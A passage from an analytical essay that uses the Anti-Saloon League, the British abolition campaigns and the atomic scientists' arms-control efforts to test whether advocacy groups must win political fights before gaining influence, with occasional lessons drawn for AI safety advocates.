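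Politicians could not measure the League's share of the result any better than historians can. They knew that the churches had threatened one man on the Republican ticket and that he alone had lost. A careful politician would have discounted the result because of the revolt against Cox, but one who expected to need only a few thousand votes next time had little reason to test whether the League could supply them. The liquor trade also took the threat seriously, and one of its publications warned readers that the League's people were able men with money and good lawyers, not fanatics.

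In 1908 the League obtained a law that let whole counties ban saloons, much broader than a law for residential districts. This sequence of a contested win followed by a larger concession fits the claim. Fear of the League may not be the whole explanation, because Pattison's successor, the Republican Andrew Harris, was an early temperance activist and friendly to the League. Still, the League's fearsome reputation probably mattered more to its later influence than its true share of the 1905 vote, which nobody knew.

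### The brewers do the same in 1908

Harris lost the governorship in November 1908 to Judson Harmon, the candidate the brewers preferred, although Ohio voted for the Republican William Howard Taft for president the same day. The head of the brewers' political committee told a private meeting that the result marked "the collapse of the Anti-Saloon League as a factor in Ohio politics", according to Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*, a history written from the suffrage campaigners' side.

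He was reporting to the people who had paid for the campaign, so he had reason to exaggerate. The brewers could claim Harris's defeat as proof of their power just as well as the League could claim Herrick's. Beating one governor had shown both sides what an organised minority might do, but it had not given the League a lasting advantage.

The League's success also provoked stronger opposition. According to DRCNet, the county law led Ohio's brewers to organise a counter-attack in 1909, and the League met stiff resistance in the legislature after 1910. The brewers and their allies could raise nearly $1.5 million for a single year's campaign. An electoral threat is also less effective when the other side can make one too. Infoplease describes the parties as afraid to commit themselves on any question that divided the two sides, because each side controlled a large block of votes.

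The League's influence in Ohio, the state of its most famous victory, was real but had to be won repeatedly. In 1914 Ohio voters repealed the county law by a majority of 46,000, six years after the League had won it. They also rejected statewide prohibition that year and again in 1917. The League finally won a statewide vote in 1918, by about 25,000, after its allies had budgeted $500,000 for the campaign.

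### From Ohio to the Constitution

The League did better in the country as a whole. By 1913 nearly half the area of the United States was dry, meaning that local or state law banned the sale of alcohol. That year Congress passed the Webb-Kenyon Act over President Taft's veto. The Act barred shipments of alcohol into dry states. The House voted 246 to 95 to override the veto, 18 votes more than the required two-thirds. Many of the members who voted to override represented dry areas whose laws the Act protected, so they had reasons to support it besides fear of the League.

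A new federal income tax removed another obstacle in the same year. Taxes on alcohol had supplied as much as 40% of federal revenue, which made national prohibition look unaffordable. The League had worked with western populists to get the constitutional amendment that allowed the income tax, and it now began campaigning for a prohibition amendment.

In December 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 for a prohibition amendment, 61 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The League then concentrated on the elections of 1916. It spent tens of millions of today's dollars in a single year and had 50,000 lecturers, fundraisers and vote counters at work. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* credits the League and its allies with electing the two-thirds majorities they needed in both houses. The United States entered the First World War five months after those elections, so wartime feeling cannot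 explain who won them. Congress approved the Eighteenth Amendment in 1917, during the war.

Peter Odegard, a political scientist who studied the League in the 1920s, called its methods "pressure politics". According to *Humanities*, an opponent could expect attacks in the dry press, floods of telegrams, private investigators and rumours about his finances. Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League*, drawing on Odegard and Kerr, calls the League the first modern pressure group organised around a single issue. These methods show that the League tried to frighten legislators, but not how many votes it changed that way.

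The congressional vote on the amendment is better evidence of fear. According to a teaching text from Oxford University Press, many members voted for the amendment because they were confident that too few states would ratify it. Legislators who count on a law failing usually don't support it, so these members apparently voted yes to avoid being punished for voting no.

The same text says that prohibition was more popular with the public than with elected officials. *Ghost of Wayne Wheeler* (2010), a blog post replying to Okrent, likewise rejects the idea that Wheeler imposed prohibition on an unwilling nation. This is consistent with the evidence of fear. If many voters already wanted the law, the League contributed by persuading reluctant legislators that those voters would remember how each legislator had voted. Its threats might have achieved much less for an unpopular cause.

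Thirty-six states had to ratify the amendment, and they took only 394 days. Smithsonian magazine attributes this speed to the income tax, the women's suffrage movement and above all the war, rather than to political organising. Several of the largest brewers had German names, and the League presented beer as the enemy's product. Wheeler secretly instigated a Senate investigation into a German-American group that brewers had funded. Humanities goes further and says national prohibition would probably have failed if America had not entered the war. The League's victories put it in a position to exploit the war, but did not create that opportunity.

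### Repeal

A constitutional amendment is the most durable kind of US law, because repealing one takes the same two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states as passing it. But opponents could weaken Prohibition without repealing it, because it depended on state governments to pay for police and prosecutors. Starrett, in *Dry Humor*, quotes Okrent's finding that only 18 states ever spent anything on enforcement. By 1927, the states still funding it together spent less than 15% of what they spent enforcing fish and game laws. Maryland never passed an enforcement law, and New York repealed its own.

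The League was still powerful at the time. Wheeler helped draft the Volstead Act, the federal enforcement law, and influenced appointments to the agency that enforced it. But voting dry had been easy for most legislators, whereas enforcement needed money every year and had to be imposed on people who wanted to drink. The League's threat had persuaded legislators to pass the ban, but it gave the League no way to make millions of people obey it.

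The way the League had won made this problem worse. Odegard's *Pressure Politics* documented the religious intolerance of its campaign. The League's attacks on Germans, Catholics and recent immigrants helped it during the war but convinced many city dwellers that the law was aimed at them, just as cities were coming to hold most of the population. The strictness of the Volstead Act also surprised many of the amendment's supporters.

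Some of the League's leaders saw the need for a different approach. Westerville Public Library's *Post-Ratification* describes how Ernest Cherrington wanted to persuade people to give up alcohol voluntarily, while Wheeler wanted to press officials to enforce the law. Wheeler's candidate won the leadership in 1924. Meanwhile, the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment had copied the League's lobbying and media tactics to campaign for repeal. The Depression then gave governments a new reason to want alcohol taxes.

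The Twenty-first Amendment repealed prohibition in December 1933. Congress had sent it to specially elected state conventions instead of the state legislatures, where the League had spent decades building its power. In most states, voters chose between delegates for and against repeal. Alcohol was the only issue in those elections, so the League's supporters could no longer decide close races fought over other issues, and they were too few to win a direct vote.

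## The British campaigns against the slave trade and slavery

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Unlike American prohibition, both bans lasted. In both campaigns, the abolitionists faced a rich industry with its own members of Parliament. They ended most of the slave trade with a bill they deliberately avoided discussing. A generation later, they won the ban on slavery after making election candidates promise to vote against it.

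### Petitions and the vote of 1792

A small, mostly Quaker committee in London began the campaign against the slave trade in 1787, and the MP William Wilberforce led it in the House of Commons. According to HistoryNet, Thomas Clarkson toured the slaving ports to collect evidence for Wilberforce. Supporters elsewhere found witnesses for the parliamentary inquiries that followed and raised money to pay for them.

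The committee also asked for petitions. About two-thirds of Manchester's men signed one in 1787, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Act for the Abolition of the Slave Trade*. Parliament received roughly 100 petitions in 1788 and more than 500 in 1792, the latter with about 400,000 signatures. The historian Seymour Drescher believes the Commons had never received so many petitions on a single subject.

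Opponents of abolition organised just as early. *Henry Dundas* (Mullen, 2021) describes how the planters and merchants of the London West India committee set up a group in 1788 to oppose it. Between 55 and 64 MPs in the Parliament elected in 1790 had West Indian connections, about twice the number of committed abolitionists. In 1792–93 the lobby spent over £2,000 defending the trade, double the abolitionists' budget. These campaigns can therefore test the conditional version of the claim, that advocates need wins once opponents have organised.

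Wilberforce's first motion to abolish the slave trade failed in 1791. He tried again on 2 April 1792, as the petitions were arriving. The home secretary, Henry Dundas, proposed adding the word "gradually". The Commons accepted the change and voted by 230 to 85 that the trade ought gradually to be abolished.

The Commons resolution did not have the force of law, although it looked like a great victory over an organised opponent. Four days after the vote, Jamaica's agent in London, Stephen Fuller, wrote that "the conquerors themselves know not what to do with it". By then members of the lobby were opening private talks with Dundas. The Commons later chose 1796 as the end date for the trade, but the House of Lords stalled by insisting on hearing its own evidence. From 1793 until the trade ended, British ships carried over 583,000 more Africans into slavery.

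### Years of defeat

The public support that had produced the vote soon began to hurt the campaign. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had revolted in August 1791, and the French Revolution was turning violent. Opponents could now portray a mass movement for liberty as imported from France. In *Robin Blackburn on the dynamics of anti-slavery* (Workers' Liberty, 2017), the historian of slavery says the resulting panic completely blocked abolition in Parliament.

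The London committee stopped meeting for seven years. It met again in 1804, and a bill passed the Commons but stalled in the Lords. The next year the lobby against abolition called abolitionism "a remnant of Jacobinism", linking it to the French revolutionaries, and the Commons rejected the bill. It was the eleventh failure in 15 years, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*. The committee had been planning a public meeting in London but dropped the plan in less than two weeks. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, thinks the committee feared the Jacobin label.

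The abolitionists gained very little from publicly defeating the slave-trade lobby in 1792. Parliament mostly ignored them for more than a decade afterward.

### The Foreign Slave Trade Act of 1806

James Stephen, Wilberforce's brother-in-law and a lawyer who handled wartime shipping cases, found another way to attack the slave trade. British ships supplied enslaved workers to foreign colonies and to captured colonies that Britain might have to return when the war with France ended. This helped Britain's present or future rivals grow sugar, so a minister could defend a ban on this part of the trade as good war policy without mentioning humanity.

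The government acted in two steps. In August 1805 the prime minister, William Pitt, issued an order restricting imports into the captured colonies, which did not need a vote in Parliament. Pitt died in January 1806, and two supporters of abolition, Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox, led the new government. Their attorney general introduced a bill that built on the order. Its full title, which Royal Museums Greenwich's *Parliamentary bills relating to the abolition of the slave trade* records, lists three aims:

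- to stop British subjects from taking slaves to foreign territories
- to make the 1805 order on captured colonies more effective
- to prevent foreign slave ships from fitting out in British ports

The third made it harder for merchants to carry on the same business under another flag.

Wilberforce and his allies seemed to pay the bill little attention. According to UK Parliament, it passed its early readings without much notice, and its opponents understood it by the third. Some understood it sooner. Hansard records that at the second reading, on 18 April 1806, General Gascoyne, an MP for the slaving port of Liverpool, complained that the bill was a scheme to abolish the trade indirectly because nobody could do it openly. It also records that at the third reading, on 1 May, another opponent, George Rose, warned that the bill would cost manufacturers £2–3 million a year.

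Gascoyne was right about the bill but could not rally the lobby against it. In the same debate, Sir William Young called it a boon to West India merchants and said that most of a large meeting of London merchants agreed with him. Planters in the older British colonies stood to gain if their foreign rivals ran short of labour. Slave owners therefore had little reason to help slave traders, and their usual alliance did not form in time.

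The decisive vote was also one of the smallest.

| Year | Question before the Commons | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | Wilberforce's first motion for abolition | 88 | 163 |
| 1792 | Resolution for gradual abolition | 230 | 85 |
| 1806 | Foreign Slave Trade Bill, third reading | 35 | 13 |
| 1806 | Fox's resolution against the trade | 114 | 15 |
| 1807 | Bill for complete abolition | 283 | 16 |

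Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* estimates that the 1806 Act closed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the British slave trade. Jones credits the two-thirds reduction to the order of 1805. The two measures overlapped, so it is safest to credit them jointly. In July 1806 Parliament also barred new ships from entering the trade for two years. When Grenville introduced the bill for complete abolition in January 1807, he was asking MPs to give up only the part of the trade that remained.

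### Whether the quiet Act needed the noisy campaign

The earlier campaign probably made the quiet one possible. It had put fifteen years of evidence and debate in front of Parliament, and the Commons had accepted the principle of abolition in 1792 and passed an abolition bill in 1804. Without that campaign, Stephen might have found no ministers willing to sponsor his idea.

The committee also wanted to remind MPs that it had public support. In the spring of 1806 it asked selected supporters to write to their MPs separately, without showing that they had been prompted. Clarkson feared that without some expression of opinion "we should appear to be losing ground". On his tour the previous year he had found old supporters as keen as ever, but people aged 18 to 25 knew little about the subject.

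But the committee ruled out public meetings, and Jones finds no evidence that public opinion affected the 1806 bill. He argues that an outcry would have done harm by showing the lobby how much the bill mattered. UK Parliament, however, describes the bill as a focus for petitions. Jones's view is better supported, because he worked from the committee's minutes and fewer than 50 MPs voted at the third reading.

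So the Act probably did depend on earlier mobilisation, but that does not mean it depended on an earlier victory. The campaign had supplied sympathetic ministers and many well-informed supporters, but it had not made MPs afraid. Although the abolitionists had already won contested votes in the Commons, those votes had produced no law, and the MPs who let the 1806 bill through were not responding to a fresh defeat. The Act is good evidence against the conditional version of the claim, since the opposing lobby had been organised for eighteen years, though its passage also depended on an unusual opportunity to divide that lobby.

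The United States banned slave imports in the same month as Britain, against even less opposition. According to *Ending the Slave Trade* (2010), most Southern planters favoured the ban. The American case therefore can't show how to overcome organised opponents.

The public had more influence on the open vote of 1807. Drescher argues that abolition had become a real issue in the general election of the previous November, though Jones thinks he overstates this. In Yorkshire, Quakers, Methodists and other Protestants outside the Church of England opposed Henry Lascelles, whose family owned plantations in Barbados. Lascelles withdrew, but his handling of the woollen industry had hurt him more.

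### What the victory of 1807 was worth

If wins create influence, the abolitionists should have had much more after 1807, and in one respect they did. Jones writes that their leaders now had more power over events than ever. The government let their new organisation, the African Institution, use the government's diplomatic bags. In 1814 a peace treaty allowed France to continue its slave trade for five years. Before the end of June, both houses of Parliament had called for changes to the treaty without anyone forcing a vote. Only about 25 petitions had arrived by then, but the abolitionists went on to raise 861, with some 755,000 signatures.

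British planters, however, did not want French rivals importing labour, so the abolitionists had no opponents on that question. The planters did oppose ending slavery in Britain's own colonies. More than 700,000 people were enslaved in the British West Indies when the ban on the trade took effect, according to *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (Taylor 2020). When the MP Thomas Fowell Buxton proposed gradual emancipation in 1823, the government steered the Commons into passing resolutions that Taylor calls meaningless, and the abolitionists made almost no progress for the next seven years. Their famous victory had given them influence mainly on questions where the planters agreed with them.

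### The pledges of 1832

The second campaign was much more openly electoral. In 1830 the Anti-Slavery Society, which now led the movement, asked voters to support only candidates who would promise to vote for abolition. Abolitionists had occasionally sought such pledges before, but they were now following the Catholic Association, which had made pledges popular by winning a by-election in County Clare for Daniel O'Connell in 1828. The abolitionists then had an apparent success of their own when Henry Brougham, whom they supported, won a seat in Yorkshire in 1830.

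In June 1831 the Society set up the Agency Committee, which paid lecturers to tour the country. The committee broke away from the Society a year later. Its lecturers taught one doctrine, that slavery was a crime before God and must end at once, and they visited 173 towns in the first six months. George Stephen, James Stephen's son and one of the committee's leaders, later estimated that the number of local societies rose from 200 to about 1,200 in a year. He was praising his own work, but the large number of petitions in 1833 makes the figure believable.

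Before the general election of December 1832 the committee, whose motto was "Bind them hand and foot", told local societies to ask every candidate whether he would vote for immediate and entire abolition. In Hull, ministers from six chapels told their congregations on 5 October to refuse their votes to anyone who had not made a clear promise. A week later one of the candidates, William Hutt, committed himself to "immediate and certain emancipation". The committee published a list of 217 candidates it considered reliable. Like the Anti-Saloon League's voters in Ohio, the committee's supporters offered their votes on a single issue.

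Jones cites an estimate that 134 pledged candidates won seats in England and Wales and perhaps 78 sympathetic members won in Scotland and Ireland. The lobby kept about twenty seats, half its previous number.

Hutt's promise shows that candidates gave way before the votes were cast because they worried about what voters might do. That supports the electoral threat explanation more than the claim that a group must first win. The threat was more believable because of O'Connell and Brougham, so the earlier wins probably helped.

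The abolitionists also benefited from a fight that other people had won. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many "rotten boroughs", seats with very few voters, which cost the pro-slavery lobby dozens of allies. It also gave the vote to men in towns whose houses were worth £10 a year. Discovering Bristol's *The politics of emancipation* describes the MPs these new voters elected as having little or no financial connection with slavery. Some abolitionist societies had suspended their own agitation early in 1832 to avoid getting in the way of reform.

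### The revolt in Jamaica

Enslaved people also put pressure on Britain to end slavery. Just after Christmas 1831, up to 60,000 rebelled in Jamaica, many believing that Britain had already freed them and that their owners were hiding the news. The revolt caused more than £1 million of damage, and 14 white people and 540 enslaved people died. Colonists blamed missionaries and destroyed their chapels, which brought Britain's Baptists and Methodists fully into the campaign.

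Taylor argues that the revolt made ministers fear losing the Caribbean to civil war if slavery continued. The revolt may also have influenced slaveholders. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, compared constituencies in England and Wales and found that MPs were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had seen revolts. He argues that revolts reduced the value of those slaves, which made a buyout more attractive to their owners. If he is right, some of the votes for abolition came from people whom the pledge campaign had neither persuaded nor frightened.

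The rebels lost, and the colonial authorities executed their leader, Sam Sharpe. Their very costly revolt still changed what politicians in London thought possible.

### The price of the 1833 Act

Even with some 200 sympathetic MPs, the abolitionists did not get what their supporters had voted for. The government's plan immediately freed only children under six. Everyone else would become an "apprentice" and work for the same master for twelve years. The government gave the enslaved no compensation but offered slaveholders a £15 million loan, which became a £20 million grant, or about 40% of the government's yearly income according to HistoryNet.

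The London leaders were ready to accept compensation for slaveholders, but many of the 339 delegates who came from the provinces in April 1833 were not. The Agency Committee had spent two years teaching them that slavery was a crime, and they saw no reason to pay those who committed it. After meeting them, Buxton reportedly said, "People's principles are the greatest nuisances in life." One provincial committee censured him. The campaign had won its seats in Parliament by making supporters uncompromising, which left its leaders less free to bargain.

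Buxton tried to cut apprenticeship to one year and lost by seven votes. The close vote persuaded the government to reduce it to seven years. The Act became law in August 1833. Jamaica's planters soon abused the new system, and abolitionists had to campaign again before it ended in 1838.

Taxpayers and the people who had to keep working for their former owners bore most of the burden of this win. Compensation may have helped the law last, because slaveholders who had taken the money had less reason to fight for a return to slavery. American brewers, by contrast, got no compensation for prohibition and had strong reason to want it repealed.

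### Williams, Drescher and Brown

Historians still disagree about why Britain acted, and how much we can learn from these campaigns depends on the answer. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the West Indian economy was in decline and that abolition had become convenient for British capitalism. If he was right, neither public victories nor expert advice had much effect, and the abolitionists only seemed to be steering policy. Mullen reports that historians now almost universally date the decline to the nineteenth century, and that the 1790s were boom years for sugar. Williams's argument is therefore weak for 1807 but stronger for 1833, especially if revolts had made slaves a worse investment.

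Drescher took the opposite view in *Econocide* (1977), whose title describes abolition as economic self-harm. He credits abolition mainly to mass public support. This is the most encouraging account for people who want AI safety to campaign in public, but it does not show that they must win political fights before they can influence outcomes. The petitioners of 1792 had enormous support but made no progress for years, and the Act of 1806 passed while they were quiet.

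In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Brown asks why a dislike of slavery that many people already felt became a campaign in the 1780s. He points to the American Revolution, which made the British argue about whether their empire was just and made opposing the slave trade a way to earn moral prestige. If he is right, politicians such as Pitt had a reason to listen before the abolitionists had defeated any opponents. His account explains the start of the campaign better than it explains the votes of 1806 and 1833.

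## Atomic scientists and the campaigns for nuclear arms control

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs are the closest historical parallel to AI safety advocates. They understood a dangerous technology because they had made it, and they tried to get governments to control it. In 1945–46 they defeated a bill that the US Army wanted, but failed to get what they cared about most, an international agreement to prevent a nuclear arms race. Later campaigners, from the 1950s to the 1980s, also had victories and defeats, and one of their defeats seems to have had a greater effect than one of their victories.

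### Private warnings and a public fight

The scientists began by advising leaders in private. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating over its control. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. In June 1945 scientists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which warned that using the bomb could start an arms race. It also had little effect. These scientists had technical authority and got involved early, two of the conditions that Belfield thought helped experts to persuade. But because of wartime secrecy, they could not appeal to anyone else when leaders ignored them.

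The bombing of Hiroshima ended that secrecy. On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted in the War Department, to govern atomic energy in the United States. It would have created a part-time commission with a powerful full-time administrator and deputy, and serving military officers could have held both posts. People who broke the commission's security rules would have faced fines of up to $100,000 and ten years in prison. May's committee planned one day of hearings and heard only from the bill's supporters.

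The scientists disagreed about whether to fight the bill. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), an undergraduate thesis that relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's history of the movement, describes a split by rank. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, joined two other senior advisers, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, in signing a telegram that endorsed the bill. He told the Los Alamos scientists that he was working to improve it and that public opposition would do harm. The advisers had worked closely with officials for years and trusted them, but many younger scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge, who had spent the war under tight security rules, did not trust them.

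The younger scientists went to Washington and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation among their allies. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard, M.I.T. Scientists Stress Dangers of Secrecy* (1945) reported that 515 scientists who had done war research at Harvard and M.I.T. had called for international control. May agreed to a second day of hearings on 18 October. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that his committee, "flooded with scientists' protests", had begun overhauling the bill. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill in the Senate, President Truman withdrew his support, and by December it was effectively dead.

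Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a bill that put a commission of five full-time civilians in charge. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, opposed it because he wanted tighter security and a larger role for the military. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves may have been the source of some of the most alarming stories. Congress added severe secrecy rules to the bill and a committee through which the armed forces could advise the commission. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June, the House passed it by 265 to 79 on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

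The McMahon Act gave the scientists only part of what they wanted. In The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*, the physicist Wendell Furry, who had lobbied Congress for full civilian control, called the revised bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been". A civilian agency did take over atomic energy development, including weapons. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that this agency held almost all of the stockpile under Truman, but that the military obtained nearly all of it starting under Eisenhower.

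The scientists won a contested fight against the Army without having won any before. They were famous, almost nobody in Congress understood the subject, and the parties had not yet taken fixed positions on it. They also did not have to defeat an industry that was already making money from the bomb. AI safety advocates have fewer of these advantages. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the public had seen what atomic bombs could do, and that governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies develop most AI.

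### Why the win did not lead to international control

If contested wins create influence, the defeat of the May-Johnson bill should have helped the scientists with their larger aim, international control of atomic energy, and at first it seemed to. In March 1946 a government committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Oppenheimer had largely drafted using many of the movement's ideas. It proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run all dangerous atomic work. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages.

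Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals. He added punishments that no country could veto, and he wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up anything comparable. The scientists were unhappy with the appointment but could not effectively oppose it, because they were outside Truman's inner circle, which made the decision. Frightening a House committee in October had not given them a say in the choice of American negotiator in March.

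Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. In December, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing his proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Even a much stronger scientists' movement would probably have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Soviet archives, notes that in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The case shows that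 a domestic win may achieve little when the outcome depends on a foreign government, but it can't show how much such a win would achieve elsewhere.

The domestic fight also hurt the international one. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the domestic fight took up time the scientists needed to think about international control and deepened the divisions among them. It probably polarised the issue too, since conservatives who sided with the military on the domestic bill also sided with it on the international plan. The resulting Act even stopped the United States from sharing atomic information with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

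The scientists' public support was narrower than their victory suggested. Surveys in September 1945 found that about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, and in October only 17% favoured international control through the UN Security Council. Many people who wanted civilians to run the American programme evidently did not want to give the bombs away. AI safety advocates could face a similar problem if voters who support rules for chatbots dislike an international agreement to limit frontier AI.

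The movement had essentially shut down by 1950 for lack of money and political support. In 1946 its public education committee dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher, and Drueding cites FBI documents that give suspected communist influence as the reason. In 1948 a congressional committee called Edward Condon, one of the movement's leading physicists, a weak link in atomic security. Other scientists in the movement had trouble getting the security clearances they needed for work. The movement began telling its members to separate political opinions from scientific facts. Some of this would have happened anyway as the Cold War began, but public campaigning had made the scientists easier to attack.

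### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

The next big campaign, against nuclear testing, began after an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific accidentally dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, on 1 March 1954. One of the crew later died. People who had felt unable to judge a plan for international control could understand the danger of radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day protest organised by Women Strike for Peace.

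Scientists also worked through less public channels. The Pugwash conferences, which began in Nova Scotia in 1957, brought together Soviet and Western scientists who could report back to their governments. The same year, President Eisenhower brought a committee of science advisers into the White House. Until then he had heard mainly from the Atomic Energy Commission and physicists such as Edward Teller, who opposed a ban. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing, and none of them resumed until the Soviet Union did in September 1961.

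The weapons laboratories and parts of the military were organised against a test ban throughout, and the campaigners had not beaten them in an election or in Congress before testing paused in 1958. If the campaigners influenced the decision to pause, this counts against the idea that advocates need to win a political fight once opponents have organised.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the campaigns contributed to arms control. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives much of the credit to a worldwide protest movement that governments could not ignore. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), describes three ways protest can move a president towards arms talks: it can make him worry about voters, strengthen his critics in Congress, or supply arguments to officials who already want talks. Only the first is an electoral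 threat. The third may best explain the late 1950s, because Eisenhower's new advisers could answer Teller on technical points while the protests gave Eisenhower a reason to listen to those advisers.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) covers the Soviet side. Soviet scientists had no voters to mobilise, but those who met foreign colleagues at Pugwash could take arguments for restraint to their own leaders. Evangelista thinks access was harder to get in Moscow than in Washington but more effective, since a Soviet leader who changed his mind did not have to persuade a legislature. American protesters could not have gained this kind of influence over Soviet leaders by winning a political fight at home.

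The American and Soviet governments also had their own reasons to want a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them, and each hoped to make it harder for other countries to develop bombs. But they could not agree on how to check for underground tests. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. They signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain on 5 August 1963, and the Senate approved it by 80 to 19 on 24 September.

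The exemption made the treaty much easier for its opponents to accept. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the country carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Public pressure best explains why both governments gave up the tests that spread fallout, since those were the ones that had alarmed people. It had much less effect on the arms race, which most people could not see. The ban has lasted, but by removing the fallout it also removed many people's reason for joining the movement, which soon shrank.

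### One vote short in 1969

In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of missiles that would shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Some of the missiles would be based near large cities. Residents around Chicago, Seattle and Boston protested, and physicists from nearby laboratories helped them with the technical arguments. The protests led President Nixon to change the plan, even though opponents had not defeated it in a vote. In March 1969 he renamed the system Safeguard and moved most of the planned sites away from cities to the bases of America's own nuclear missiles.

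Moving the sites didn't satisfy the scientists, many of whom thought the system would not work and would encourage the Soviet Union to build more missiles. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had both advised the government on weapons, had explained in *Scientific American* in 1968 how cheap decoys could defeat it. Senators took up these arguments. Edmund Muskie said in a statement in the Congressional Record that he was confident the Senate would follow the president if the need were clear and the system were certain to protect the missiles, but that reality was far more complex.

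The opposition nearly lost its chance because of a disagreement over tactics. Senators John Sherman Cooper and Philip Hart wanted to stop deployment but allow research. Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican, refused to vote any money for Safeguard, even for research. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* describes how Cooper and Hart's supporters persuaded her to offer a new amendment that would halt all work on Safeguard but allow research on other systems, and then united behind it. The Senate split 50–50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew's vote against the amendment made the result 50 to 51. Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54* omits Agnew's vote and gives the result as 50–50.

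| Date | Amendment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 1968 | Cooper: no missile-defence money from this bill before July 1969 | 34 | 52 |
| 6 August 1969 | Smith: no money for any work on Safeguard | 11 | 89 |
| 6 August 1969 | Smith: no Safeguard, but research on other systems | 50 | 51 |
| 6 August 1969 | Hart: research but no deployment | 49 | 51 |
| 12 August 1970 | Cooper: no money for additional sites | 47 | 52 |

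Opponents of missile defence lost all of these votes. Yet Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of negotiations, according to Lang's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty* (2017). The treaty limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a later agreement cut that to one site. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 to 2. The United States completed a single Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

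A narrow loss could matter this much because Nixon had to ask Congress for the money again every year. After a tie, a single senator's change of mind could end the programme, so Nixon had good reason to trade Safeguard away while he still had it. In University of Toronto's *Washington, DC to External- Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*, a cable of 30 June 1969, Canada's ambassador in Washington had predicted a vote of perhaps 51 to 49 and thought the administration might still retreat unless it built up a significant majority. A narrow loss on a law that needs no further votes would put much less pressure on the winners.

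The administration's defenders argued in 1970 that the United States needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and they could later say that the Soviet Union signed only because the Senate had kept the programme alive. This is plausible and compatible with the first explanation, since the near defeat made Nixon more willing to trade Safeguard and the approval gave him something to trade. If Smith's amendment had passed, its supporters would have won the vote but might not have got a treaty.

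Neither explanation accounts for the change in Soviet thinking. In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin had told American leaders that defending one's people was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem. Emanuel Adler, writing in 1992 in the same journal issue as Haas, traced the opposite idea, that defences can make war more likely, to a small network of American scientists and strategists. They had developed the idea by about 1960, brought it into the Kennedy administration and argued for it in meetings with Soviet scientists. Evangelista also credits such meetings with helping to change Soviet thinking. But Soviet leaders had reason to fear an expensive race against better American technology, and they might have changed their minds without the scientists' help.

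The missile-defence case is strong evidence against the view that advocates must win political fights once the other side has organised. The White House, the Pentagon and the contractors all supported Safeguard, yet its opponents got much of what they wanted without winning a major vote. But the Vietnam War helped them by making many senators doubt the military's requests for the first time.

### The nuclear freeze

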